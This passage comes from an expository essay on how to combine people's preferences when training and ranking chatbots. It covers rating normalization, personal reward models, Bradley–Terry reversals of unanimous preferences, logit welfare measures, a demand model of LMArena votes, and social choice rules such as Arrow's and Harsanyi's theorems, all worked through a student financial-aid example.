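| Standardized | 0.63 | 0.24 | −0.87 |

As with percentiles, the gap between Omit and Full now counts equally for both groups. Only Brief's position within each student's range still reflects how strong that student's preferences are.

Rescaling corrects an error if high-income students give similar ratings because they avoid the ends of the scale, but it removes the most important fact in the example if they do so because little is at stake for them. A developer can't tell which from the ratings, since they are identical in both cases. Normalizing gives every rater roughly equal influence, while a raw average gives every point on the scale equal weight. Choosing between them is therefore an ethical decision, although papers usually present it as a data processing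 step.

Some economists defend equal influence as a principle. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) start from people's preferences over gambles between outcomes, which give each person cardinal utilities on a separate scale. They show that the only rule satisfying their axioms is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up. The axioms are weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for group decisions. They explain that the main change is to Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. They drop the part that prevents the ranking from responding to how strong people's preferences are.

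The drawback of rescaling is that options nobody wants can affect the result. Suppose a fourth response, Wrong, states a false application deadline and is worth 0 to every student. Rescaling from 0 to 1 now gives Brief 0.95, Full 0.93 and Omit 0.82, so Omit falls from first place to third. Adding Wrong barely changes the low-income students' range but widens the high-income students' range from 0.05 to 0.55, which shrinks the difference between Omit and Full on their new scale. Standardizing leads to the same reversal.

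Someone therefore has to decide which options set the ends of each person's scale. Rescaling separately for each prompt treats every prompt as equally important to every rater. Rescaling once across all of a rater's prompts would give the question about aid more weight for low-income students, if they care less about the other prompts.

Rescaling and standardizing are rival ways to give people equal influence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that equalizing variance, as standardizing does, is better than earlier statistical methods because it most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Rescaling and standardizing give the same order in the running example, but they can give different orders when some raters spread their scores evenly and others put nearly all of theirs at the two ends.

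### Estimating a reward for each person

A developer without ratings can try to estimate personal rewards from comparisons, if each rater makes several and the data record who made them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called low-rank reward modeling, which keeps the number of comparisons small. It treats each rater's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic rewards that all raters share:

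$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, b_k(x, y)$$

Here $b_k$ is the $k$-th basic reward and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that rater $i$ puts on it. Once training has fixed the basic rewards, a developer can estimate a new rater's handful of weights from a few comparisons. To use personal rewards in training, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting one reward model per group of raters, averaging the rewards, and relabeling each pair of responses so that the one with the higher average wins. This requires extra training and memory for each group.

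Personal rewards also have a scale problem, because a Bradley–Terry fit infers the size of a utility gap from how reliably a rater chooses. For a rater with choice consistency β, the fit recovers β times the utility gap. Averaging the fitted rewards therefore gives more weight to consistent raters, as if they had spread their ratings more widely. If high-income students are about nine times as consistent as low-income students, perhaps because they have more time to read the responses, Omit again has the higher average.

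### Why weighted sums are special

Averaging is not the only way to combine personal rewards. A developer could rank responses by the reward of the group that fares worst, known as the max-min rule, or by the product of the groups' rewards, known as Nash welfare. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, only affine combinations give a well-defined target. An affine combination is a constant plus a weighted sum:

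$$f = a_0 + \sum_g a_g\, r_g(y)$$

where $r_g(y)$ is the reward of response $y$ for group $g$ and $a_g$ is the group's weight.

Shirali and colleagues assume that a rater in group $g$ prefers $y$ to $z$ with a probability that depends only on $r_g(y) - r_g(z)$. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of these probabilities, so even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the constant. They call a target well defined if it ranks responses the same way whatever constant is added to each group's rewards.

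Max-min fails this test in the running example. With the original utilities as rewards, Brief wins because its worst-off group gets 0.53, compared with 0.50 for Full and 0.10 for Omit. Adding 1 to all of the low-income students' rewards doesn't change anyone's predicted choices, but high-income students then have the lower reward under every response, and Omit wins with 0.55. The average passes the test, since the same change raises it by 0.2 for all three responses.

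In the general proof, the change in $f$ between two responses can depend only on the differences in the groups' rewards, since the constants must not matter. If $\psi$ gives the change for each set of differences, then $f(r) = f(0) + \psi(r)$, where $r$ is the list of the groups' rewards. Applying the same condition to two successive changes gives $\psi(r + d) = \psi(r) + \psi(d)$, and a continuous or monotone function with this property must be linear. The test concerns only the order of responses, so the cube of a weighted sum would also pass, but it would rank responses the same way as the sum itself.

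The result depends on several assumptions, including that the set of responses is rich enough for rewards to take any value within some range. All groups must also share the same formula linking rewards to choices, which fixes the units of everyone's rewards in advance. If groups could differ in choice consistency (β), one could double a group's rewards and halve its β without changing any prediction. That could change the ranking by average reward, and the only weighted sums to pass the test would be those that ignore every group but one. The theorem therefore assumes much of the interpersonal comparison that average utility needs.

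The theorem also requires the combined score for a response to depend only on the rewards for that response. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda score doesn't meet this condition and so falls outside the theorem, although it too ranks responses the same way whatever the constants are. An average of rewards rescaled from 0 to 1 also falls outside the theorem, and the constants don't affect its ranking because subtracting each group's lowest reward removes them. The same is true of a max-min rule that uses each group's gain over a baseline response. This rule selects Omit when Omit is the baseline, because any other response makes high-income students slightly worse off, and it selects Full when Full is the baseline. The theorem thus rules out max-min on raw rewards, but it doesn't determine whether to use a raw average, a normalized average or the Borda score.

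Equal weights do not follow from the proof either. Shirali and colleagues defend them by arguing that unequal weights need a strong justification. They also call how to aggregate a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. "Well-defined" here means that comparisons can determine the target, so a rule that is not well-defined may still be the right one for someone with better information.

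### How a pooled reward can contradict every rater

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference when it is a weighted sum of fixed features. A reward model has this form if training adjusts only its last layer. Average utility and the Borda score cannot reverse a unanimous preference.

Their proof uses six responses, which fit the running example well. Give each response two features, how little it says about aid and how easy it is to read, and add an edited version of each response:

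| Response | Little about aid | Easy to read | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | 2 | 1 | 1.94 |
| Omit, edited | 1.9 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Brief | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Brief, edited | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, edited | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

High-income students rank responses with a weight of 1 on the first feature and 4 on the second. Low-income students use weights of −1 and 0, since they want information about aid and don't mind the reading. Both groups rank Omit, Brief and Full as before. Everyone prefers the edited version of Full to the original, high-income students because it is easier to read and low-income students because it has more information about aid.

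Suppose all students compare all pairs without mistakes. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts a weight of about 0.93 on saying little about aid and 0.08 on being easy to read, so the edited version of Full scores lower than the original. The same weights must fit all 15 pairs. Most pairs differ a lot in how much they say about aid, and the 80% majority on those pairs raises the first weight. That feature alone explains most of the spacing between Omit, Brief and Full, so readability gets little weight. The two versions of Full have nearly the same features, so getting their order wrong adds very little to the penalty. More data would not help, because the fit already uses the exact preferences of the whole population.

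Ge and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of penalties that includes the Bradley–Terry one, and they stress that it is theoretical. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note a wrong parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem. They also cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to polynomial rewards of limited degree, so using a somewhat more flexible model does not necessarily avoid it.

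Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur in data from a deliberation experiment, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups at a time and fitted a weighted sum of 768 fixed text features. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. The Borda rule could account for some of the majority reversals. A fitting method they designed to avoid reversals cut the rates to 0.44% and 1.72% with the same features, so most of the reversals came from the Bradley–Terry fit. The rates may differ for commercial reward models, which often train their features as well, and agreement among five people is weaker than agreement across a whole population.

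Averaging personal rewards avoids the problem as long as each personal reward ranks the pair correctly. If every group's reward is higher for one response, any average with positive weights is also higher for that response, whatever scales the groups use. In the example, the students' average weights are 0.6 for saying little about aid and 3.2 for being easy to read. With these weights, the edited version of Full 0.1 scores higher than the original.

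## Welfare in random utility theory

Win rates and average rewards both score one response at a time, as if everyone had to receive it. Economists who study choices among products or commuting routes more often measure how much a person gains from being able to pick from a set of options. They do this with random utility models, from which the Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived.

### How choice probabilities arise

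In a random utility model, a person's total utility for option $j$ has two parts:

$$U_j = u_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The systematic utility $u_j$ depends on things the researcher can describe, such as the option's features. The random term $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a passing mood or a misread sentence. The person picks the option with the highest sum $u_j + \varepsilon_j$. The researcher cannot observe the random terms, so the model predicts only how likely each choice is.

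The logit model assumes that the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with

$$P(\varepsilon_j \le t) = \exp(-e^{-\beta t})$$

Here β is choice consistency, as before. The standard deviation of the random term is about 1.28/β, so consistent people have small random terms. The chance that every option's total utility is below $t$ is the product of the separate chances:

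$$P(\text{all } U_k \le t) = \exp(-e^{-\beta t} S), \qquad S = \sum_k e^{\beta u_k}$$

To find the chance that the person picks $j$, take the probability density of $U_j$ at $t$, multiply it by the chance that all other options are below $t$, and integrate over $t$:

$$P(j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta e^{\beta u_j} e^{-\beta t} \exp(-e^{-\beta t} S)\,dt = \frac{e^{\beta u_j}}{S}$$

(Substituting $w = e^{-\beta t}$ makes the integral easy.) With two options, this is the formula used earlier for a single rater who wavers.

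### The value of a set of options

The same product gives the distribution of the best total utility in the set. It is another Gumbel distribution, with mean

$$E[\max_j U_j] = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_j e^{\beta u_j} + \frac{0.577}{\beta}$$

The logarithm divided by β is called the log-sum, a measure Huw Williams and Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. The constant 0.577/β is the same for every set of options, so it does not affect comparisons between sets.

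The derivative of the log-sum with respect to $u_j$ is the choice probability $P(j)$. A small improvement in one option therefore benefits a person by the size of the improvement times the chance that they pick it. Teaching notes from EPFL use this fact to connect the log-sum to consumer surplus, the area under a demand curve. If the options' utilities change one at a time and we add up the areas under the probability curves, most terms cancel, leaving the difference between the log-sums before and after the changes.

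In the running example, suppose students choose freely between Omit and Full and make no mistakes. High-income students get 0.55 from Omit and low-income students get 0.90 from Full, so the average is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.62. The best single response for everyone, Brief, gives an average of 0.584. A chatbot could offer this choice by asking students whether they want to read about financial aid.

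A win rate cannot measure this advantage. Full wins only 20% of its comparisons with Omit, but adding it to a menu that contained only Omit raises average utility from 0.46 to 0.62. A response that most people reject can be very valuable as an option, because those who reject it can choose another.

### From utility to money

Economists usually express surplus in dollars, because utility has no natural unit. The standard reference for choices among separate options is Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*. Suppose option $j$ costs $p_j$ dollars and each dollar spent lowers utility by α, so the systematic utility is $u_j - \alpha p_j$. Economists call α the marginal utility of income. Dividing the change in the log-sum by α gives the change in surplus:

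$$\Delta CS = \frac{1}{\alpha\beta}\left[\ln \sum_{\text{new}} e^{\beta(u_j - \alpha p_j)} - \ln \sum_{\text{old}} e^{\beta(u_j - \alpha p_j)}\right]$$

If a dollar is worth 0.01 in utility to a low-income student who makes no mistakes, removing Full from a free menu that also contains Omit lowers that student's utility by 0.80, which is equivalent to losing $80. The formula treats α as fixed. Batley and Dekker (2019), in *The Intuition Behind Income Effects of Price Changes in Discrete Choice Models*, argue that for price changes the formula applies only to a single choice without non-linear income effects.

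Adding up dollars across people also requires an interpersonal comparison. Giving everyone Full instead of Omit lowers each high-income student's utility by 0.05 and raises each low-income student's by 0.80, so average utility rises by 0.12. But if a dollar is worth more than four times as much to low-income students as to high-income students, the total in dollars falls, because low-income students would pay little money even for a large benefit.

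### Strength of preference and consistency

A logit fit recovers only the scale β times the utility gap, so choices alone cannot separate how much people care from how reliably they choose. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that researchers therefore usually set the scale to 1, but warns that it still exists even when the data cannot identify it. Swait and Louviere (1993) found in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* that market researchers often overlooked this. Fitted utilities shrink as the error variance grows, so two groups with the same tastes can have different estimates.

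Conversely, two groups can choose at the same rates when their utility gaps differ. Suppose high-income students choose with β = 20 and low-income students with β = 1.25, and each group picks its favorite of Omit and Full 73% of the time. Fitting a separate logit to each group then gives preferences of equal strength, even though the low-income students' utility gap is 16 times as large.

Prices can solve part of this problem. A model fit to choices among priced options estimates αβ for price and β times the utility gap for quality. Dividing the second estimate by the first cancels β and gives the gap in dollars. Voters on Arena don't pay for the responses they compare, so this method can't be used on their votes.

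A win rate also depends on both strength and consistency. If all students have the same β, Omit's win rate over Full is

$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.05\beta}} + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{0.80\beta}}$$

| β | High-income students who pick Omit | Low-income students who pick Omit | Omit's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 1.8% | 45.3% |
| 10.2 | 62.5% | 0.03% | 50% |
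| 20 | 73.1% | almost 0% | 58.5% |
| 100 | 99.3% | almost 0% | 79.5% |

The utilities are the same in every row, but Full wins at β = 5 and Omit wins at β = 20. At β = 5, high-income students barely notice a utility gap of 0.05 and split almost evenly, while low-income students nearly always recognize a gap of 0.80. Inconsistent choices thus make the win rate depend partly on how strongly students prefer a response. As raters become more careful, high-income students pick Omit more reliably, and this dependence disappears. Training raters better could therefore make the response with the lower average utility win instead.

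### One consumer for a whole population

A logit model fitted to pooled choices describes one imaginary person whose changing preferences reproduce the population's behavior. Economists call this person a representative consumer. When students choose between Omit and Full without mistakes, 80% pick Omit. A single person with β = 1 and utilities of 1.39 for Omit and 0 for Full would also pick Omit 80% of the time. That person sometimes prefers Full, whereas each real student always makes the same choice.

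The difference matters as soon as someone uses the imaginary person to measure welfare. Adding Full to a menu that contained only Omit raises this person's log-sum from 1.39 to 1.61, a gain of 0.22. In a plain logit model, a new option that attracts a share $s$ of choices always adds

$$-\ln(1-s)$$

to the log-sum when β = 1. Only the share appears in this formula, so the estimated gain would still be 0.22 if Full were worth just 0.11 to low-income students. Their true gain, averaged over all students, would fall from 0.16 to 0.002. A surplus estimated this way contains no more information about how much people care than a win rate does.

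A representative consumer can even get the direction of a change wrong. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, and separately Michael Jerison, constructed economies in which an imaginary consumer's choices match total demand exactly, but that consumer prefers a situation that every actual consumer considers worse. Alan Kirman drew on such results in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) to argue against using representative consumers to analyze whole economies. These examples concern purchases at market prices, so they do not show that votes on chatbots have the same problem. But the reward models with fixed features discussed in the previous section can also reverse a unanimous preference.

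### A demand model of LMArena

Economists often replace the representative consumer with a population of simulated people whose tastes differ. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) applies this method to 241,768 comparisons on LMArena from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. The paper concentrates on English-speaking users and uses 85,257 observations in the estimation.

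In Caoui's model, a user's utility for a response depends on the response's formatting, readability and tone, and on the language model's benchmark scores and other capabilities. It also includes a quality term for each language model and a random term. The weight a user puts on each feature varies with the prompt, which Caoui summarizes with three numbers computed from its text, and from person to person, through a draw from a normal distribution.

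Caoui also uses "both bad" votes, which users cast when neither response reaches a threshold of acceptability. The model treats this threshold as an outside option and sets its average utility to zero. The outside option provides information that a win rate lacks, since two terrible responses and two excellent ones can produce the same win rate. "Both bad" votes fell from 18.8% of English comparisons in 2024 to 11.4% in 2025, which suggests that responses improved in absolute terms, unless users became easier to please.

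The estimates imply that, for an average prompt, practically all users value higher benchmark scores, but about 40% dislike tables and 47% dislike emojis. These shares depend on assuming that tastes are normally distributed. The 2025 data also identify users only within a session, and sessions average about 1.2 comparisons, so the data rarely show whether a person's tastes stay the same. Caoui instead infers differences between people from how a model's results vary with its opponent.

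In this model, every user's random term has the same variance, so users who vote more consistently get more weight in the average surplus, as they do in an average of fitted personal rewards.

Caoui then compares the 11 models in a July 2024 market with the 22 in a July 2025 market, under two assumptions about how people use them. Users either pick the best model for each prompt or choose one company for everything. Surplus is in utils, the units of the fitted utility scale:

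| How users choose | July 2024 | July 2025 | Gain in utils | Gain in percent | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for each prompt | 4.60 | 6.35 | 1.75 | 38% | $37.4 |
| One company for everything | 3.38 | 5.21 | 1.83 | 54% | $52.9 |

By this measure, better capabilities and new models account for about 60% of the gain, and changes in style and formatting account for the rest. For coding, capabilities and new models account for 71%.

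The two gains in utils are almost equal, so the range from 38% to 54% mainly reflects different starting levels rather than uncertainty about how much users gained. As TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory* explains, utility has no absolute zero, so only differences have meaning. If every surplus in the table were one util higher, both gains in utils would stay the same, but the percentages would fall to 31% and 42%. The percentages are meaningful only if the threshold for a "both bad" vote is the right zero. Caoui's draft reports that the results are robust to a threshold that changes over time, but the appendix it cites for this is empty.

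### Where the dollars come from

Arena's votes contain no prices, so Caoui takes the dollar scale from a survey, which found that the average US user would have to be paid $98 to give up AI chatbots for a month. Caoui assigns this value to July 2024 and multiplies it by the percentage gains. Since the percentages depend on the choice of zero, the dollar amounts do too. A util is worth about $21 if users pick the best model for each prompt, and $29 if they choose one company.

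Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, obtained the $98 by asking each of about 1,500 respondents whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for one random amount between $1 and $500. They fitted a logit to the answers to estimate the share of users who would keep access at each price, then took the area under that curve up to $500 as the mean. This is also a random utility estimate, with money among the options, although the question was hypothetical.

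The survey took place in July 2025, the end of Caoui's period. The *Wall Street Journal* article that Caoui cites for the figure may explain the mismatch. In the passage that *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes, the $98 appears just after a mention of a late-2024 survey of how many people use the tools. If the $98 dates from July 2025, the same percentages imply a gain of $27 to $34 a month instead of $37 to $53.

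The mean is also a poor guide to a typical user's valuation. The median in July 2025 was only $3.39, so half of users would have given up the tools for a month for less than $4. Some users valued them very highly, and in the March 2026 survey 12% of respondents refused even $500. By then the mean had risen to $124.50 and the median to about $11. Frequent users had a median valuation $36.9 higher than infrequent users, and use at work added $9.1.

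Caoui reports gains by topic but not by user. The simulation gives all users the same mix of prompts, based on data from ChatGPT, so it cannot represent someone who uses chatbots only for mathematics. But it does draw different tastes for each simulated person, so it could estimate how many people lost when companies replaced older models. Such losses are plausible. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because many users preferred the older model's style. Average utility can rise even when some users lose. Suppose the company in the running example replaced both Omit and Full with a response worth 0.80 to high-income students and 0.10 to low-income ones. Average utility would rise from 0.62 to 0.66, but low-income students would lose 0.80 each.

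The simulation also leaves out people who don't use chatbots, and Arena's voters are unusually interested in the technology. Caoui suggests that these voters notice quality differences more than most people do, which would make the estimated gains an upper bound.

### Is the random term taste or error?

The log-sum counts the random term as part of what a person gains. This makes sense if the term reflects real tastes that the researcher cannot see. If it reflects mistakes, picking an option with a high random term does the person no good, and their expected benefit is the average systematic utility of what they pick:

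$$\sum_j P(j)\,u_j$$

The difference can be large. With β = 5 and a choice between Omit and Full, the menu is worth 0.71 by the log-sum, leaving out the constant. If the random term is pure error, the menu is worth 0.60, barely more than giving everyone Brief, and Brief for everyone would be better if β fell below about 2.6. McFadden similarly distinguishes decision utility, which determines what people choose, from experienced utility, which they get from what they chose. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may choose Omit with full confidence, even if Full would serve her better.

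Caoui's result depends on how one interprets the random term. The number of models doubled between the two markets, and in Caoui's framework, adding an exact copy of every 2024 model would raise surplus by ln 2, or 0.69 utils. That is about 40% of the gain when users pick the best model for each prompt. A second copy may help someone who can read both responses before choosing. But Caoui assumes that users pick a model before seeing its response, based on the style they expect, while the log-sum still includes the gain from choosing the model with the best random term.

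Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, treat the random term as error. In their theory, a user with several tasks picks a model for each one or leaves the choice to a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. The choice follows the logit formula, and welfare is the value of the chosen responses. They prove that adding a model that is better overall than every existing one can lower welfare. This can happen when each existing model is best at a different task, because users sometimes choose the new model over the one that is best for their task.

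Suppose one model is worth 10 on the first task and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and β = 1. Users pick the right specialist almost every time and get an average of almost 10 per task. Now suppose we add a third model worth 6 on both tasks. Its total is higher than either specialist's, but users pick it about 2% of the time, which lowers their average to 9.93.

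Donahue and Raghavan show that improving an existing model can also make users worse off. In their example, model A is worth 5 and model B improves from 1 to 4. Users now mistake B for the better model more often, and their expected benefit falls from about 4.9 to 4.7. The log-sum rises from 5.02 to 5.31, so users lose if the random term is error but gain if it is part of their utility. The loss depends on the form of the errors, and Donahue and Raghavan construct another choice rule under which an improvement never hurts users.

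Donahue and Raghavan then consider a developer who can divide a fixed amount of quality among tasks. If the total is large enough, the developer maximizes the win rate by spreading quality so that the new model wins equally often on every task. Users would do better if the developer concentrated on one task and left the others to existing models. To bring the win rate closer to user welfare, Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance that users pick a response by the response's value. They prove that whenever the ordinary win rate leads a developer to equalize wins across tasks, the weighted version gives users higher welfare. Leaderboard operators would have to ask voters for that value, perhaps as a rating from 1 to 10, so the weighted win rate would again depend on voters using the scale in the same way.

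## Welfare measures from social choice theory

Adding up utilities is one way to judge an outcome that helps some people and hurts others. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, has several other welfare measures. They differ in how much weight they give to people who do badly and in how much a developer has to know about each person to calculate them.

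### The measures, applied to the running example

The worst-off rule, which is the max-min rule from earlier, ranks responses by the lowest utility that anyone gets. Economists associate it with the philosopher John Rawls. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also define leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the utility of the next-worst-off person.

Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities together. With $n$ people, taking the $n$-th root of the product gives the geometric mean:

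$$\text{Nash}(y) = \Big(\prod_i u_i(y)\Big)^{1/n}$$

The Nash welfare of Omit is $0.55^{0.8} \times 0.10^{0.2}$, or 0.39. A very low utility lowers this product more than it lowers an average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have an average utility of 2, but Nash welfare is 2 for the first and 1.73 for the second.

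Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a single formula that covers all of these:

$$W_\gamma(y) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(y)^{1-\gamma}\Big)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

The parameter γ sets how strongly the measure penalizes a response for inequality. The formula gives average utility at γ = 0, Nash welfare as γ approaches 1, and the worst-off rule as γ grows without limit.

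Quantile welfare instead measures utility at one position in the distribution. The tenth percentile, for example, is the utility of a person who is better off than only a tenth of the population, and the 50th percentile is the median. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) proposes this measure for health policy, where economists usually use the average. Choosing a lower quantile means more aversion to inequality, and the worst-off rule is the limiting case.

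The purely ordinal rules, such as the Borda score and the Copeland rule, use only each person's ranking. The measures give these scores:

| Measure | Omit | Brief | Full | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.46 | 0.584 | 0.58 | Brief |
| Worst-off | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Brief |
| Nash welfare | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Brief |
| Tenth percentile | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Brief |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Omit |
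| Borda score (uniform pool) | 80% | 50% | 20% | Omit |
| Majority contests won (Copeland) | 2 | 1 | 0 | Omit |

Brief comes first for every γ from zero upwards, so the degree of inequality aversion within that family doesn't affect which option wins here. The choice of quantile matters much more. Any quantile below the 20th percentile selects Brief, any between the 20th and the 80th selects Omit, and any above the 80th selects Full, because the best-off fifth under Full are the low-income students. These cutoffs depend on the sizes of the groups, so if only 5% of students had low incomes, even the 10th percentile would select Omit.

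A quantile can also stay the same when some people gain and nobody loses. If low-income students' utility from Omit rises from 0.10 to 0.50, Omit's median utility remains 0.55. Manski and Mullahy describe a remedy in which the planner ranks several quantiles by priority and uses the next one whenever two options tie.

### What each measure has to compare

In the 1970s, Amartya Sen classified welfare measures by the information they use. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results. The method, which the earlier test of max-min on fitted rewards also used, is to identify which changes to the utility numbers lose no real information, and then accept a measure only if those changes never alter its ranking.

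| What the planner can compare | Changes that lose no information | Measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only each person's own ranking | Any change that keeps each person's order | Borda, Copeland |
| Levels: who is better off than whom | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Worst-off, leximin, quantiles |
| Gains: who gains more than whom | The same multiplier for everyone, any constant for each person | Average utility |
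| Each person's gains over their own zero | Any positive multiplier for each person | Nash welfare |

The ordinal rules pass in every row. In the two middle cases, a few further conditions nearly determine the measure. Roberts reports that when only gains are comparable, versions of the conditions in Arrow's theorem (below) plus equal treatment of people leave only average utility. When only levels are comparable, they leave only rules that depend on one position in the distribution, and adding a minimal concern for equality leaves only the worst-off rule. Quantile welfare is therefore less demanding than average utility in that it doesn't use the size of gains, but it still requires interpersonal comparisons. To use the median, someone must judge that a high-income student with Full (0.50) is worse off than a low-income student with Brief (0.80).

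Nash welfare avoids interpersonal comparisons, so multiplying every low-income student's utilities by ten leaves its ranking unchanged. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, shows that standard conditions lead to the Nash ranking when each person has a fixed reference point and utilities can't be compared between people. But the ranking depends on the reference point. Adding 1 to every high-income student's utilities puts Full first, at 1.35 against 1.34 for Brief, because the same losses are now smaller as a percentage. A developer might set zero at having no chatbot, or at the threshold for a "both bad" vote. The product also stops making sense if a response leaves someone below zero.

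One vote per rater is not enough to apply the worst-off rule or Nash welfare, because indifferent raters and sharply divided ones can produce the same votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences, which would let a developer maximize any of the measures.

Rough interpersonal comparisons can still be useful. Roberts quotes Sen's remark that few people would struggle to accept that Nero gained less from burning Rome than the other Romans lost. Sen proposes ranking two outcomes only when every reasonable way of scaling people's utilities puts them in the same order. Suppose a developer is confident only that the two student groups' scales differ by no more than a factor of two. Brief and Full then both have a higher average utility than Omit, because Omit would overtake Full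 only if high-income students' utilities counted more than four times as much. The developer could therefore reject Omit, but couldn't choose between Brief and Full, because a difference in scale of just over 20% can reverse their order.

Researchers are still working out what would make utilities comparable between people. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement, which generalizes the practice of pricing everything in one good. Such a unit determines each person's utilities except for an added constant, which is enough for average utility but not for the worst-off rule. Someone still has to choose the unit, and that choice can determine the result, as switching to dollars can for Omit and Full.

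### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the whole group while meeting four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a complete and consistent group ranking whatever rankings people have.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Independence: the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
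- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. The Borda score violates independence, because where people rank Z can affect the order of X and Y. Majority voting violates the first condition, because it can rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

Sen showed that cardinal utilities alone don't solve Arrow's problem. As Blackorby and Bossert explain, independence requires a rule to rank two options using only people's utilities for those two, so each person contributes two numbers. If each person's scale has its own unit and zero, then a low-income student's 0.10 for Omit and 0.90 for Full carry the same information as 0.50 and 0.51, because stretching and shifting the scale turns one pair into the other. The rule can use only which number is higher, so Arrow's problem remains.

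The main objection is that Arrow's conditions exclude information needed to judge welfare. Sen responded by allowing interpersonal comparisons. Another response is to drop independence, since a person's ranking of other options is evidence about how much they care. Roberts describes a planner who wants to maximize average utility but has only rankings. The planner has no reason to expect the utility gap between neighboring options to be larger in one person's ranking than in another's, so the planner counts all gaps as equal, which gives the Borda rule. This is a sensible guess without more information, but it fails in the running example because the gaps are systematically larger for low-income students.

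Arrow's own view also changed. In 1951 he wrote that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's (quoted in Manski 2025, *What is the general Welfare?*). In 1978, for the purposes of one paper, he accepted the utilitarian starting point that each person has some measure of satisfaction.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 for adding up utilities. The argument concerns gambles, such as a chatbot that writes Full with a chance of 70% and Omit otherwise. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which relies on the theorem to justify a reward model that adds up users' utilities, states its premises:

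- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their chances.
- The group's ranking of gambles also follows expected utility, and treats people symmetrically.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group must then rank gambles by the sum of people's utilities. The main step is short. By the third premise, the group's score for a gamble depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Call this score $W$, and let $u$ and $v$ be the lists for two outcomes. A gamble that gives the first outcome with probability $p$ has the list $pu + (1-p)v$. Since the group also follows expected utility,

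$$W(pu + (1-p)v) = p\,W(u) + (1-p)\,W(v)$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for all gambles. Without the symmetry premise, the weights can differ from person to person.

The main objection, which Sen raised and John Weymark developed, is that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare. They describe how people choose between gambles, so they reflect both how good an outcome is and how cautious the person is. They also have no common unit across people. In the running example, a low-income student is indifferent between Brief for certain and a gamble with an 87.5% chance of Full and a 12.5% chance of Omit. For a high-income student, the equivalent gamble has a 40% chance of Full and a 60% chance of Omit. These preferences determine where Brief falls within each student's own utility range, but they don't show that one range is sixteen times as wide as the other.

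Equal weights are therefore undefined until someone chooses a utility scale for each person. The average of raw utilities and the average of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 are both weighted sums, but the first selects Brief and the second selects Omit. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities but doesn't determine how much weight each person's gains should get.

### Majority cycles

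Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the circles in majority voting with three people choosing a color:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

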